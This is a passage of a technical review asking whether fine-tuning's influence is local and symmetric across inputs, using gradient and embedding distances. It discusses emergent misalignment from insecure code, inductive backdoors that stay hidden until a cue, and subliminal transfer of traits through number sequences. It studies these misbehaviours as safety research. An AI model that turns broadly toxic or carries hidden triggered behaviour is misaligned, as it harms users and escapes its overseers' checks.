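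*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) finds that real fine-tuning systematically departs from the expectation that large models have very little overlap of this kind. The paper explains the expectation geometrically: in a space with very many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any small fixed set of directions, so unrelated fine-tuning should hardly ever affect safety.

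*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) shows how large the departure can be. Nadaf calculated how the language model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct's first update on various texts would affect its preference for harmful over harmless answers to unrelated questions. The cosine between the update and the gradient of that preference was 0.0192 for code with security flaws and 0.0233 for harmless chat, both several thousand times larger than the 0.0000029 for a random direction.

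A cosine of 0.02 corresponds to an angle of 88.9°. If the gradients of most pairs of texts are about this far apart, the triangle inequality can't help with untested questions, because two gradients that are each 88.9° from a third can be at almost any angle to each other.

### Computing the distance before the update

Gradient distance saves work when a developer compares many pairs of inputs, because the gradients are available before the update and can be reused. To compare 1,000 candidate examples with 1,000 test questions, a developer needs 2,000 gradients and their inner products. Trying out each example separately would take 1,000 updates and a million evaluations. For a single pair, gradient distance saves no work over running the training step, and it always requires the trained model. Memory is also a difficulty, because each gradient contains one number for every parameter the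 developer trains. Sridharan and colleagues describe storing the gradient of every example as infeasible and say that the usual remedy, random compression, reduces accuracy.

A distance computed before the update would be more useful if it also predicted the effect of many steps. The tangent kernel changes during training, but Ren and Sutherland consider it reasonable to assume that it changes slowly in fine-tuning. Nadaf tested such a forecast by fine-tuning the Qwen model on flawed code, and separately on the same code presented as teaching material. Across 75 clusters of test prompts, the overlap at the first step correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with the later change in the model's preference for harmful answers. The relationship was almost the same after 375 steps as after 20.

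This is a prediction because Nadaf measured the overlap before the model had changed. But Nadaf acknowledges that most of the correlation reflects how easily the model's preference shifts on a given prompt, whichever of the two datasets it trains on. The overlap is much less informative about which training data are dangerous. Harmless chat had more overlap than flawed code, and flawed code with the link between prompt and answer destroyed had even more, at 0.0316.

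*Follow the Gradient* (2026) reports a weaker result from a similar approach, which uses gradients to trace harmful behaviour back to training data. It measures success by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. For a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, the AUC was 0.604 with gradients taken after the model was fine-tuned on insecure code, but 0.552 with gradients taken before. When the harmful answers came from a different family of models, gradients from models that had not yet been fine-tuned did little better than chance. A developer therefore can't assume that a gradient distance measured in one model will hold for another.

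## The case that narrow training reaches distant inputs

Sceptics of both kinds of locality can point to an old theoretical argument that a learner would need far too many examples if each one affected only its predictions on similar inputs. They can also cite experiments in which fine-tuning a language model on a narrow set of texts changed its answers on quite different subjects.

### What a local learner cannot learn

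Bengio, Delalleau and Le Roux (2005), in *The Curse of Dimensionality for Local Kernel Machines*, studied models whose prediction at a point depends mostly on nearby training examples. If we divide the input space into small neighbourhoods, such a model needs examples in every neighbourhood where the correct answer differs from that in an adjacent one. The number of neighbourhoods can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. In one standard form of kernel regression, matching the accuracy of 100 examples in one dimension takes on the order of 100^((4 + D)/5) examples in D dimensions, which is a million when D is 11.

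Dimension matters less than how often the correct answer changes. If a straight line crosses the boundary between two classes m times, a classifier built from equally wide Gaussians, each centred on a training example, needs at least m/2 Gaussians and therefore at least m/2 examples. Bengio and colleagues draw a wavy boundary that a line crosses 19 times. Learning it takes at least 10 Gaussians, although a sine function describes it with a few numbers.

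Their most striking case is parity, the question of whether a string of zeros and ones contains an even number of ones. Flipping any bit changes the answer, so all of a string's nearest neighbours have the opposite label. A nearest-neighbour model mislabels a new string if its training data include any of that string's nearest neighbours. In *The Curse of Highly Variable Functions for Local Kernel Machines*, a shorter paper on the same results, Bengio and colleagues prove that a sum of equally wide Gaussians centred on strings of d bits, plus a constant, needs at least 2^(d−1) Gaussians to classify every string correctly. For 20 bits, that is 524,288 Gaussians, half the number of possible strings.

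The proof adds one bit at a time and at first leaves out the constant. Let γ, between 0 and 1, be the kernel's value for two strings that differ in one bit. Let a be the height of the Gaussian for a string that ends in 0 and has an even number of ones, and let b be the height for its twin, which differs only in the last bit. Among strings ending in 0, the twin's Gaussian has the same shape as the string's own but is scaled down by the factor γ, so the pair equals one Gaussian of height a + γb. Among strings ending in 1, the pair equals one of height b + γa. If the claim holds for d − 1 bits, the first height must be positive and the second negative, which is possible only if a is positive and b is negative. Every string therefore needs its own Gaussian, and adding a constant reduces the number needed by at most half.

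If a deep network learns a function like this from far fewer examples, its training examples must affect predictions in regions where it has seen none. But deep networks don't always escape the limit. *The subset parity learning problem*, an online essay, argues that no new architecture can solve parity when the learner doesn't know which bits matter.

A defender of locality can accept all of this and measure similarity by something other than distance between raw inputs. The review *Representation Learning* (2012) notes that learning a representation and then applying a kernel machine to it is equivalent to learning the kernel. Suppose a model first counts the ones in a 20-bit string and then looks for the training string with the nearest count. It needs only 21 examples, one for each count from 0 to 20. This model is local in the count, but training it on ten ones followed by ten zeros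 determines its answer for ten zeros followed by ten ones, which differs in every bit. The 2005 argument is therefore a strong argument against using distance between raw inputs, but it does not rule out embedding distance or gradient distance.

### Narrow fine-tuning with broad effects

The best-known experiment on language models is by Jan Betley and co-workers, who first reported it in 2025 and published it in *Nature* in 2026. They fine-tuned models on answers containing code with security flaws. According to the summary in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models, most markedly GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, then also behaved in toxic and problematic ways on general prompts. One such prompt was "I am bored". Betley's team called this emergent misalignment.

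Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code presented as teaching material. A distance based on wording cannot easily explain the second result, because adding an educational purpose to a request removed the effect but hardly changed how far the text is from "I am bored". An upper bound based on such a distance can still hold, but it must be high enough to allow the effect of the harmful version, so it is far too high for the harmless one.

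Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found the effect with data written by people. They trained models on either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answers to chemistry questions from a public question-and-answer site. Both sets caused broad misalignment, and the downvoted answers caused more. The effect varied across questions. In one example, harmlessness scores ranged from 73 to 99, where higher scores are safer.

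Training on harmless data can also change answers to unrelated questions. In *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to answer requests for a bird species with names that went out of use after the 19th century. The model began to answer other questions as if it were living in that century. It gave the number of US states as 38 and named the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. The dataset had only 208 examples, each used three times. In another experiment, a model trained to name only Israeli dishes when asked for a dish gave partisan pro-Israel answers to political questions. Betley and colleagues reproduced some of the results on open models. They also showed that such behaviour can stay hidden until a certain cue appears in the prompt, even a cue that was never in the training data.

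Betley and colleagues compare three characters the model could adopt: a modern assistant, a 19th-century speaker, and an assistant that is 19th-century only when asked about birds. The modern assistant fits the data badly. Even if it gave an old name one time in ten, 208 old names in a row would have a probability of 10⁻²⁰⁸. The other two fit equally well, so the choice between them depends on which was more natural for the model before this training. Betley and colleagues suggest it was the 19th-century speaker, because GPT-4.1's earlier training data contained many texts by such speakers and none by people who sounded 19th-century only when discussing birds.

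If this is right, the distance between a question about birds and one about American states explains little. The effect depends on whether one character would answer both in an old-fashioned way, which in turn depends on everything the model has read. Betley and colleagues regard their account as an explanation after the fact. They offer no general theory for predicting such effects and think finding one may be difficult.

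### Preferences passed on through numbers

In 2025 Alex Cloud and co-workers reported a stranger effect, subliminal learning. A teacher model instructed to love cats writes sequences of numbers. The researchers discard anything that isn't a number and fine-tune a student model on the rest. The student, which has never seen the instruction, then tends to name the cat as its favourite animal. Li, Ying and colleagues repeated this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026). The student chose cats in 3.1% of answers before training and 91.1% afterwards. A student trained on numbers from a teacher without the instruction chose them in 2.9%.

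A version with handwritten digits shows that the transfer depends on the teacher and student starting from the same initial weights. The network has ten outputs for the digits and a few auxiliary outputs with no meaning. The teacher learns to classify digits using only the ten digit outputs. The student learns to copy the teacher's auxiliary outputs on images of random noise. Its training includes no digits or labels, yet in Li and colleagues' experiment it classified 75.2% of digits correctly when it shared the teacher's initial weights. With different initial weights, it classified 9.5% correctly, about the same as guessing.

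Cloud and co-workers proved a theorem that explains this for a single step. Let Δ be the small change that training made to the teacher's parameters, and let J be the matrix of derivatives of the auxiliary outputs on a noise image with respect to the parameters. The student still has the initial parameters, so its outputs on that image differ from the teacher's by about J · Δ. A gradient step on half the squared difference moves the student by

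Δₛ = η · Jᵀ · J · Δ

The inner product of this movement with the teacher's is

Δ · Δₛ = η · |J · Δ|²

which is never negative. The student therefore never moves against the teacher, whatever image it trains on. If the teacher's change was itself one gradient step on the digit task, then Δ points in the direction that lowers the loss on digits, and the student's step also lowers that loss or leaves it unchanged. With different initial weights, the gap between the two models' outputs no longer comes from Δ, so the argument fails.

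The formula also shows that learning digits changed the auxiliary outputs on the noise image. Otherwise, J · Δ would be zero and the student would learn nothing from that image. Digits and noise are therefore closer in gradient distance than they look. Pixel distance explains the results less well, because real digit images transferred less than random noise did. Li and colleagues found the same pattern in the language model when they varied the prompts that the cat-loving teacher responded to. Students chose cats in 90.8% of answers after training on random numbers, 63.1% after random gibberish and 34.3% after medical questions, although a medical question resembles a question about animals more than a row of digits does.

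Later work found the effect only under narrow conditions. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained students on 10,000 number sequences each, using low-rank adapters like those in the refusal experiments. Transfer was strongest at an intermediate rank and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, a short text before the user's question that tells the model what it is. The table shows how often students with rank-8 adapters mentioned wolves when their teacher favored wolves.

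| System prompt in training | Tested with Qwen prompt | Tested with empty prompt | Tested with ChatGPT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.8% | 12.9% | 18.8% |
| Empty | 1.6% | 19.9% | 18.0% |
| ChatGPT | 0.9% | 13.0% | 97.9% |

In each column, the two students trained with a different prompt have nearly the same results. This suggests that training under one system prompt barely changed the answers under the others. Nief and colleagues also recovered most of the effect by switching the adapters on only at the word "Qwen". A request for numbers and a question about animals have little in common, but in these experiments both followed the same opening words, and the preference became tied to those words.

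*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) treats the teacher as something close to a random network, which a student can decode only if it has the same weights. This would also explain why shuffling the numbers within each answer destroys the effect. But the one-step theorem can't be the whole explanation for language models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that in three models the effect appeared with low-rank adapters and an adaptive optimiser such as Adam. It did not appear when training all the weights or when using plain gradient descent, the method the theorem describes, even when the training loss got about as low.

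### A single text or problem

All of these runs used hundreds of examples or more. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing the effect of a single example in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*. They used a language model to help write 1,320 short texts, each ending in one of 12 keywords, and taught them to models one at a time. Each text took one of the eight places in a batch for 20 to 40 batches in a row. After a model had learned a text in which the colour of joy was vermilion, it also used "vermilion" for sand, polluted water and human skin.

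Sun and colleagues call this priming. They measured it by dividing the keyword's probability after training by its probability before, averaged over prompts on the same theme. Of the eight properties they measured before training, the keyword's probability in the new text best predicted priming. Priming was common when that probability was below about one in a thousand, and there was very little above that level. This was true of PaLM-2, Gemma and Llama models. The pattern was already clear after three presentations of a text, spaced 20 batches apart.

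The predictor depends on how surprising the training text was, not on the prompt whose answer changed. The one-step formula does not easily explain this, because surprise enters it through G, the gap between the model's prediction and the correct token. G has a length of at least 0.9 when the keyword's probability is one in ten and at most 1.41 when it is one in 100,000, so surprise should not change the size of the first step much. A rarer keyword does need a larger total change before the model has learned it, which might explain the extra priming. Sun and colleagues tested this idea by checking whether priming rose in step with learning. It did in PaLM-2 but not in Llama or Gemma, and they say they do not yet understand the mechanism.

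Priming also had limits that fit the locality view. The effect was much weaker, though not zero, for prompts on another theme, such as countries or jobs after a text about a colour. Because the score is a ratio, a tenfold rise can also mean a change from one in a million to one in 100,000, which a cap on absolute probability would barely restrict.

The size of the effect depends on how the model learns the text, which is a more serious problem for a cap based on distance alone. When Sun and colleagues discarded the largest 8% of the parameter updates, PaLM-2 still learned the texts, but priming fell by a median of 96%. Rewriting the texts that caused the most priming, so that they led up to the keyword gradually, cut priming by a median of 75%.

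Another case of training on one example comes from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for generating correct answers. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports that a model trained on a single maths problem reached 74% on MATH500, a test of 500 problems. The gains were not always largest in the training problem's own branch of mathematics. For example, training on one number theory problem led to a lower number theory score than training on a precalculus problem.

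*Mirage or Method?* (2025) tried the same with logic puzzles and found the opposite. Training on one puzzle improved results on puzzles of that type but not on other types. The effects of ordinary fine-tuning can also spread less than a developer would like. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen and Chaudhry, 2025) calls fine-tuning's generalisation "surprisingly narrow" in some cases. The sceptics' case therefore rests more on how hard it is to predict when training will reach far than on how far it usually reaches.

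### Many small influences

A defender of locality can reply to the larger experiments that the conjecture caps only the effect of one example. If each example moves a distant answer by at most ε, then N examples that push the same way can move it by up to Nε, so a large total change is compatible with a small cap. The table therefore divides the total change by the number of times an example was presented, and assigns each example in a batch its share of the step.

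| Experiment | Presentations | Total change | Average for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old bird names | 624 | at most 100 points | at most 0.16 points |
| Wolf preference, ChatGPT prompt | 10,000 in one pass | about 80 points | 0.008 points |
| Digits learned from noise | 300,000 | about 45 points | 0.00015 points |

The first row holds without any measurement, because no probability can rise by more than 100 percentage points. The second row assumes that the model mentioned wolves about 18% of the time before training, as the mismatched students did. If training made several passes through the data, the average would be even lower. Each number sequence had to multiply the odds of the model mentioning wolves by only about 1.0005.

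The third row comes from *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026), which followed the digit experiment step by step. The one-step theorem holds only near the shared starting point and doesn't guarantee that later steps keep helping, as *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out. Kitkana and Arora trained 100 students for five passes over 60,000 noise images, or about 295 steps, and the students classified 55.3% of digits correctly on average.

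At each step, Kitkana and Arora measured the angle between the gradient for copying the teacher and the gradient for classifying digits. The average cosine was 0.0075, or about 89.6°. Their network has about 270,000 parameters, and two random directions in a space that large typically have a cosine of about 0.002, positive or negative. The measured value was only about four times larger, but it was positive on 78% of steps. Influences with random signs mostly cancel, so 295 of them typically add up to about 17 times the size of one, compared with 295 times if they all have the same sign.

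Kitkana and Arora then removed the small part of each step that helped with digits. The students copied the teacher just as well, but their accuracy on digits fell to 10.1%. This is strong evidence that the tiny overlap caused the whole effect. Weakening the overlap early in training lowered accuracy only to 49.0%.

There is also reason to expect a consistent sign in language models. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) divides the probability of the teacher's answers under the cat-loving instruction by their probability under a neutral one. A single sequence of numbers may be more probable under the neutral instruction. But the average log of this ratio over everything the teacher writes is a KL divergence, which cannot be negative. The data as a whole therefore favour the instruction the teacher was given.

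The accumulation reply is sound, and it protects the conjecture from most of these experiments, but the protected claim is of little help to a developer with a large dataset. If a developer has 10,000 examples, will accept a change of up to 5 points in some distant answer, and doesn't know the signs of the individual effects, the cap at that distance must be below 0.0005 points per example. The effect per example in the wolf data was 16 times that.

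Checking examples one by one would not have revealed a problem. Nief and colleagues tested each student with 5,000 responses, so the sampling error was about half a point, nearly 70 times the average effect of one sequence. Reading the model's probabilities directly would remove this error, but the developer would still need to know whether the examples push the model in the same direction, which can't be determined from the distance between inputs.

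The reply is also weakest where training used the fewest examples, because three presentations of one text leave little room for effects to accumulate. How to interpret the maths problem result depends on what "influence" means. If it means the effect of one step, the improvement is spread over the 1,860 steps the model had taken when it reached 74%. If it means the effect of fine-tuning on one example, as in the experiments with Phi-3, all of the improvement is due to a single example, though the model was learning from many different solutions that it had written itself.

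### Closeness inside the model

The other reply is that inputs that people see as unrelated may be close together in the model's representation. According to Zhang and colleagues, Minegishi and co-workers found that training data for emergent misalignment resemble a "harmful" direction in the model's internal activity. Training that strengthens the features in such data would also strengthen harmful features that share the same space.

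Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They fine-tuned six models on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice, in 12 combinations, and tested them on 822 prompts from real chatbot users. They recorded each model's internal activity on every test prompt before fine-tuning, and measured its cosine distance from the average activity on the training prompts. Another language model then rated how evil the fine-tuned models' answers were.

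Answers were less evil on prompts farther from the training data, with a rank correlation that averaged −0.73. The correlation was only −0.07 in the original models, so the pattern can't be explained simply by nearby prompts having always drawn worse answers. The distance could also be calculated before the training whose effects it predicted.

The correlation of −0.73 overstates how well distance predicts individual answers. Li and colleagues averaged the ratings over groups of up to 20 prompts at similar distances before computing it, and reported the result from the layer of each model where it was strongest, though many other layers showed the trend too. In the three advice datasets, the nearer prompts also tended to be more open-ended, which gives a model more room to say something evil. This was not the case for insecure code. Zhang and colleagues predicted scores for individual questions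 from the original model's activity, but explained only 20% to 50% of the variance. They also report in their slides that the more a test prompt's activity overlapped with that of the training prompts, the more similarly fine-tuning shifted the two.

Topic alone can be a poor measure of how close two inputs are. Li and colleagues rewrote medical advice as computer code and insecure code as advice. Training on the code versions caused about half as much misalignment on average as training on the advice versions. The test questions were ordinary chat, so a shared format seems to have mattered at least as much as a shared topic.

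A useful bound must hold across models, and some of these relationships do. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) compares how often fine-tuned models show a trained trait, such as flattery, inside and outside the training domain. After a standard rescaling of the rates, five models fell close to a single line for each pair of domains. For a model left out of the fit, the line explained a median of 94% of the variance for flattery and 67% for unsafe behaviour. The slope is somewhat like a distance between the two domains, but it also depends on the training method, since updating only the early layers can make it steeper.

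Other results suggest that fine-tuning can change distances inside a model. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) studies models trained to behave in a certain way only after a particular opening text. An earlier round of fine-tuning made the effects of this training spread more widely beyond the opening text. It also brought the model's internal representation of its character under that text closer to that of its default character. This supports the idea that internal distance governs how far training spreads, but it also means that each round of fine-tuning can make earlier measurements of that distance out of date.

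*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) provides the clearest evidence that text similarity alone does not determine how training on one input affects others. The researchers fine-tuned copies of a model saved at different points in its original training, all on the same insecure code. Some copies became more misaligned and others slightly safer, and the direction switched repeatedly from one saved copy to the next. Because the training data and test questions were identical throughout, no distance computed from the texts can explain the difference. The content of the original training also matters. In the artificial tasks of *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), misalignment learned on one hard task spread more widely when the original training had contained more of the misaligned behaviour. The ratio of this spread to the effect on the trained task rose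 from about 0.20 to 0.37.

Under the second reply, then, a developer can no longer compute a distance once and reuse it. The bound may also become too loose. If bird names and the number of American states are close because the same character answers both, then many other questions are close to bird names for the same reason. By the triangle inequality, those questions are also fairly close to each other, as with the chatbot that learned to answer everything in French. The wolf experiment suggests one remedy, since changing the system prompt was enough to separate questions that would otherwise have been close.

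## Whether influence is the same in both directions

A metric gives each pair of inputs one distance, so bird names are as close to the number of American states as the number of states is to bird names. But influence can be stronger in one direction than the other. Training GPT-4.1 on old bird names changed its answer about the number of states, but this doesn't show whether training it on an outdated number of states would make it use old bird names.

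### One small step

For a single small step of plain gradient descent, the effects on the loss do match. Let g be the gradient of the loss at x, and g' the gradient of the loss at x'. A step on x moves the parameters by −η · g. Jain, Sasoglu and Montanari (2026), in *Train on Validation (ToV)*, show that the loss at x' then falls by approximately

η · g · g'

Swapping x and x' leaves this unchanged, so each example lowers (or raises) the other's loss by the same amount.

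Jain and colleagues use this to choose fine-tuning data. A developer with a few samples of a task and a large pool of candidate training examples can fine-tune once on the samples and see which candidates' losses change most. This replaces taking a training step on each candidate and measuring the loss on the samples. In tests with Llama-3-8B, the method chose better data than *LESS* (2024), which compares gradients, in four of five experiments. This shows that the reversed effects are useful for ranking candidates, but it doesn't establish that influence is equal in both directions. Jain and colleagues kept the learning rate on the samples at a tenth of its usual value because the approximation may fail for large updates.

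Changes in predictions are not symmetric, even for a small step. With squared loss, the loss gradient is the error times the gradient of the output, so a step on x changes the prediction at x' in proportion to the error at x times the tangent kernel K. The change in the loss at x' is also proportional to the error at x', which makes it about the same in both directions. Suppose the output is too high by 2 at x and by 0.1 at x', K is 5 and the learning rate is 0.001. A step on x lowers the prediction at x' by 0.01, while a step on x' lowers the prediction at x by 0.0005, a twentieth as much. In both cases, the loss at the other input falls by about 0.001.

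### What breaks the symmetry

Larger steps break the symmetry in the losses too. The table uses the same two inputs and a linear model, so its figures are exact apart from rounding.

| Learning rate | Change in loss at x' after a step on x | Change in loss at x after a step on x' |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | −0.00095 | −0.00100 |
| 0.01 | −0.0050 | −0.0100 |
| 0.1 | +0.40 | −0.099 |

In the last row, the step on x lowers the prediction at x' by 1, far past the correct answer. So training on x makes the prediction at x' worse, even though training on x' improves the prediction at x. Ren describes joint work that sorts pairs of training examples into interchangeable pairs, pairs with little effect on each other, and contradictory pairs, in which training on either example makes the prediction on the other worse. The pair in the last row fits none of these types.

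In a neural network, the gradients also change during a step. *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (Bell, Geyer and colleagues, 2023) gives an exact formula for the change in output over one step. It combines the trained example's gradient at the start of the step with the other input's gradient averaged along the step. Because the formula treats the two inputs differently, it is asymmetric, and the asymmetry shrinks in proportion to the step size.

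Long training adds another cause. A step on x at time s changes the parameters, and every later step then shrinks, stretches or turns that change. In the analysis in *Train on Validation (ToV)*, the effect on the loss at x' at a later time t is proportional to

g'ₜ · Hₜ₋₁ ⋯ Hₛ₊₁ · gₛ

Each matrix H depends on the curvature of the training loss at that step. Swapping the inputs gives gₜ · Hₜ₋₁ ⋯ Hₛ₊₁ · g'ₛ. The two expressions can differ because the gradients change between s and t, and because a product of symmetric matrices is usually not symmetric.

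The directions agree again if training settles at a strict minimum of the loss, where any small change to the parameters increases the loss. Both effects then approach a multiple of g' · Q⁻¹ · g, where Q is the Hessian of the training loss. Jain and colleagues consider a strict minimum unrealistic for fine-tuning because the model has so many parameters. They prove a similar agreement for a linear model with more parameters than examples, which they think approximates fine-tuning reasonably well.

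Optimisers can break the symmetry in a single step, however small. Suppose a model has two parameters, and the loss gradients are (10, −1) at A and (1, 2) at B. Their inner product is 8, so a plain step on either example lowers the other's loss by 8η. Now suppose the optimiser uses only the sign of each number in the gradient:

- A step on A moves the parameters by −η · (1, −1). The loss at B changes by −η · (1 − 2), so it rises by η.
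- A step on B moves the parameters by −η · (1, 1). The loss at A changes by −η · (10 − 1), so it falls by 9η.

Sign updates are a fair model of the early steps of Adam, which developers often use for language models. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) found that fine-tuning with sign updates performed about as well as fine-tuning with Adam. For sign updates, the paper derives a replacement for the tangent kernel called the "Asymmetric SignGD Kernel", which is the inner product of one input's gradient with the signs of the other's.

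This also undermines the bound based on the angle between gradients. The gradients (2, 1) and (1, −2) are perpendicular, so under that bound neither example should affect the other. With sign updates, however, a step on the first example raises the second's loss by η, and a step on the second lowers the first's by η.

Over a longer run, Adam's rescaling depends on running averages of past gradients, and *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) explains that these averages carry an example's effect into later steps. Ignoring these effects can cause large errors. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*, found that influence scores designed for plain gradient descent had a correlation of only about 0.11 with examples' true contributions under Adam. *LESS* avoids part of the problem by treating the two inputs differently. It compares the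 Adam update from the training example with the plain gradient of the test example.

### The mirrored influence study

Ko, Kang and colleagues (*The Mirrored Influence Hypothesis*, 2024) retrained models to test whether influence is symmetric. In one direction, they measured how much leaving out training data changed the loss on test data. In the other, they added the test data to the training set and measured how much the loss on the training data changed.

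Ko and colleagues measured the correlation between influence in the two directions for single pairs of images, using the ten test images with the highest loss, and averaged the results. For logistic regression, the average correlation was 0.967 on CIFAR-10 and above 0.99 on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (clothing images). The rankings agreed less well, with rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.90, which they attribute partly to many nearly tied values.

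For a small convolutional network, random variation between training runs hid the effects of single images. Ko and colleagues therefore compared a clean test set with 30 groups of training images, in which the share of mislabelled images rose from 0% to 100%. They report the correlation on CIFAR-10 as 0.885 in a figure caption but 0.855 in a table.

The network result is weak evidence about pairs of examples. Training on a group with many wrong labels makes the model worse on clean test images, and training on clean images makes it worse at predicting the wrong labels. The share of wrong labels therefore moves both measurements in the same direction, so the correlation could be high even if individual images affected each other very unequally. Correlation also ignores scale, so it would still be 1 if every influence in one direction were ten times its counterpart.

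Some common estimates of influence can't show whether influence is the same in both directions, because they give the same value both ways by construction. Ko and colleagues show this for the Hessian formula and for TracIn, which adds up inner products of gradients from several points in training.

### Single examples and what a good learner should do

Matelsky and colleagues object to symmetry itself. They list six properties that they would want influence to have:

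- **Semantics:** influence generally decreases with distance in a space that represents meaning.
- **Sparsity and selectivity:** most examples tell the model nothing about most others, and clean examples strongly affect noisy ones but not the reverse.
- **Transitivity and causality:** if A causes B and B causes C, the model becomes more likely to say that A causes C.
- **Ontology:** learning that all mammals have hearts implies that elephants do, but not that everything with a heart is an elephant.
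- **Compositionality:** if A is part of B and B is part of C, then A is part of C.
- **Logical implication:** influence respects negation and statements of uncertainty.

Several of these need a direction.

Their simplest experiment used a small convolutional network trained to classify clothing. They fine-tuned it on one image of a handwritten digit at a time, labeling each kind of digit as a type of clothing (7s as shoes, for example), and measured the change in loss on other digit images. Influence was roughly equal in both directions. It was strongest between images of the same digit, but 2s and 9s also influenced each other somewhat, which the researchers attributed to their similar appearance.

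They then added random noise to the pixels. They wanted the network to learn less from noisy images, but it did not distinguish them from clean ones, so a noisy image affected a clean one as much as the clean one affected it.

Training on a mislabelled example can change predictions on a clean one more than training on the clean one changes predictions on the mislabelled one. In the one-step formula, the error at x is large when x has a wrong label that the model gives very low probability, and small when x is a clean example that the model already fits. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) notes that mislabelled examples tend to have large "self-influence", a quantity proportional to the squared length of the gradient.

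The conjecture doesn't require the two influences to be equal, so a defender can accept that equal influence would be a poor way to learn. If clean examples strongly affected noisy ones but noisy examples had no effect on clean ones, a symmetric cap could still hold in both directions. However, the cap would have to be high enough to allow the clean example's strong effect, so a developer couldn't use it to show that the noisy example is harmless.

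Matelsky and colleagues tested Phi-3 with sentences containing invented words, such as "a klarbu is a pimjon", so that the model could not already know the facts, and repeated each test with ten sets of words. They describe influence in Phi-3 as generally asymmetric, but the asymmetry did not follow the logic of the sentences. After training separately on "A is bigger than B" and "B is bigger than C", the model was as likely to produce "C is bigger than A" as "A is bigger than C". Putting both facts in one training example partly fixed this.

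Influence depended strongly on wording and only weakly on meaning. The choice of invented words made a large difference, and even an unrelated sentence about hibernating frogs had a slight effect. Training on a sentence often affected another sentence more than the one trained on.

When the researchers put the facts in the prompt instead of training on them, influence followed the logic better and was more asymmetric in every set of sentences. They sometimes describe fine-tuning as symmetric by comparison, but it can still be asymmetric in absolute terms. One small step of plain gradient descent would have given nearly symmetric changes in loss. The asymmetry in fine-tuning could come from using an optimiser like Adam or from taking steps too large for this near-symmetry to hold.

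Phi-3 is a 2024 model that was small for its time, so its failures at logic may not carry over to current models. The asymmetry caused by the optimiser and the step size doesn't depend on the model's age.

### Newer tests on whole tasks

Larger models also show asymmetry, at least between tasks. Siboni and Rostami (2026), in *A helps B while B hurts A*, generated eight types of exercise from the same collection of neuroscience papers. They fine-tuned models on mixtures of 6,000 examples and estimated how accuracy on one type changed when another type replaced an average one in the mixture. With Qwen3-32B, training on definitions raised accuracy on multi-hop questions, which require combining several facts, by 5.3 percentage points, while training on multi-hop questions lowered accuracy on definitions by 1.2 points.

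Influence clearly differed between the two directions in 14 of 28 task pairs for Qwen3-32B and 13 of 28 for a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. The two effects clearly had opposite signs in 3 pairs for Qwen and 4 for Mistral. Across three sets of experiments, the correlation between each effect and its reverse was 0.26 to 0.30, although estimation error explains part of the gap from 1. Tasks also differ in how much they can improve, which makes accuracy gains unequal even if the underlying changes are similar.

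Siboni and Rostami conclude that no symmetric score can represent effects with different signs in the two directions. This rules out using such a score to predict whether training will help, but a cap on influence concerns only the size of the effect. The strongest harm they found also occurred in both directions. Training on exercises in criticising research methods lowered accuracy on multi-hop questions by almost 10 points in both models, and training on multi-hop questions harmed the critiques more than training on any other type did.

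In *Donors and Recipients*, Dymkiewicz, Vulić and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned nine models, each time on one of four tasks in one of 11 languages. When the task stayed the same and the language changed, training on Hindi or Bengali raised scores in other languages by 0.97 points on average, while training on other languages raised scores in those two by 0.72. Training on English raised Bengali scores more than training on Hindi did, although Hindi is more closely related to Bengali. The task or language tested explained more of the variation than the task or language used for training.

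Training history can also matter. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) compared bilingual models that learned English second with models that learned it first, and found that the dominant language had the stronger effect on the other.

These experiments show that differences in influence between the two directions can remain after averaging over hundreds or thousands of examples. Because they average, they don't show how unequal the influences between two single examples are.

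### When a symmetric cap is too loose

A symmetric cap must be at least as large as the stronger influence, so it overstates the weaker one by at least the ratio of the two. For definitions and multi-hop questions, that ratio is about four. The overstatement matters when the developer's tolerance lies between the two influences. Suppose training on x changes the prediction on x' by 0.01, training on x' changes the prediction on x by 0.5, and the developer will accept a change of 0.05. A symmetric cap can't show that training on x is safe, because the cap must be at least 0.5.

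The triangle inequality can spread this looseness to other pairs. Suppose the earlier input B has an influence of 0.5 on every other input, and all other influences, including those on B, are 0.01. The cap for A and C was 25 times too high because the shortest path ran through B, with A's influence on B counted as 0.5. If we give each direction its own length, the step from A to B has length 4.605 and the step from B to C has length 0.693. The path through B is then longer than the direct path from A to C, which has length 4.605, so the cap falls to the true value of 0.01.

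A developer usually needs to know only how training examples influence the answers to questions that users will ask. But word overlap, embedding distance and the angle between gradients are all symmetric, so a cap on influence in one direction needs further information. For a small plain gradient step, the error at the training example is enough, because multiplying a symmetric function of distance by that error accounts for the asymmetry in predictions. With sign updates, the sizes of the error and of the training example's gradient make no difference. The change in a prediction is then at most η times the sum of the absolute values in the gradient at the affected input, so the correction has to use that gradient instead.

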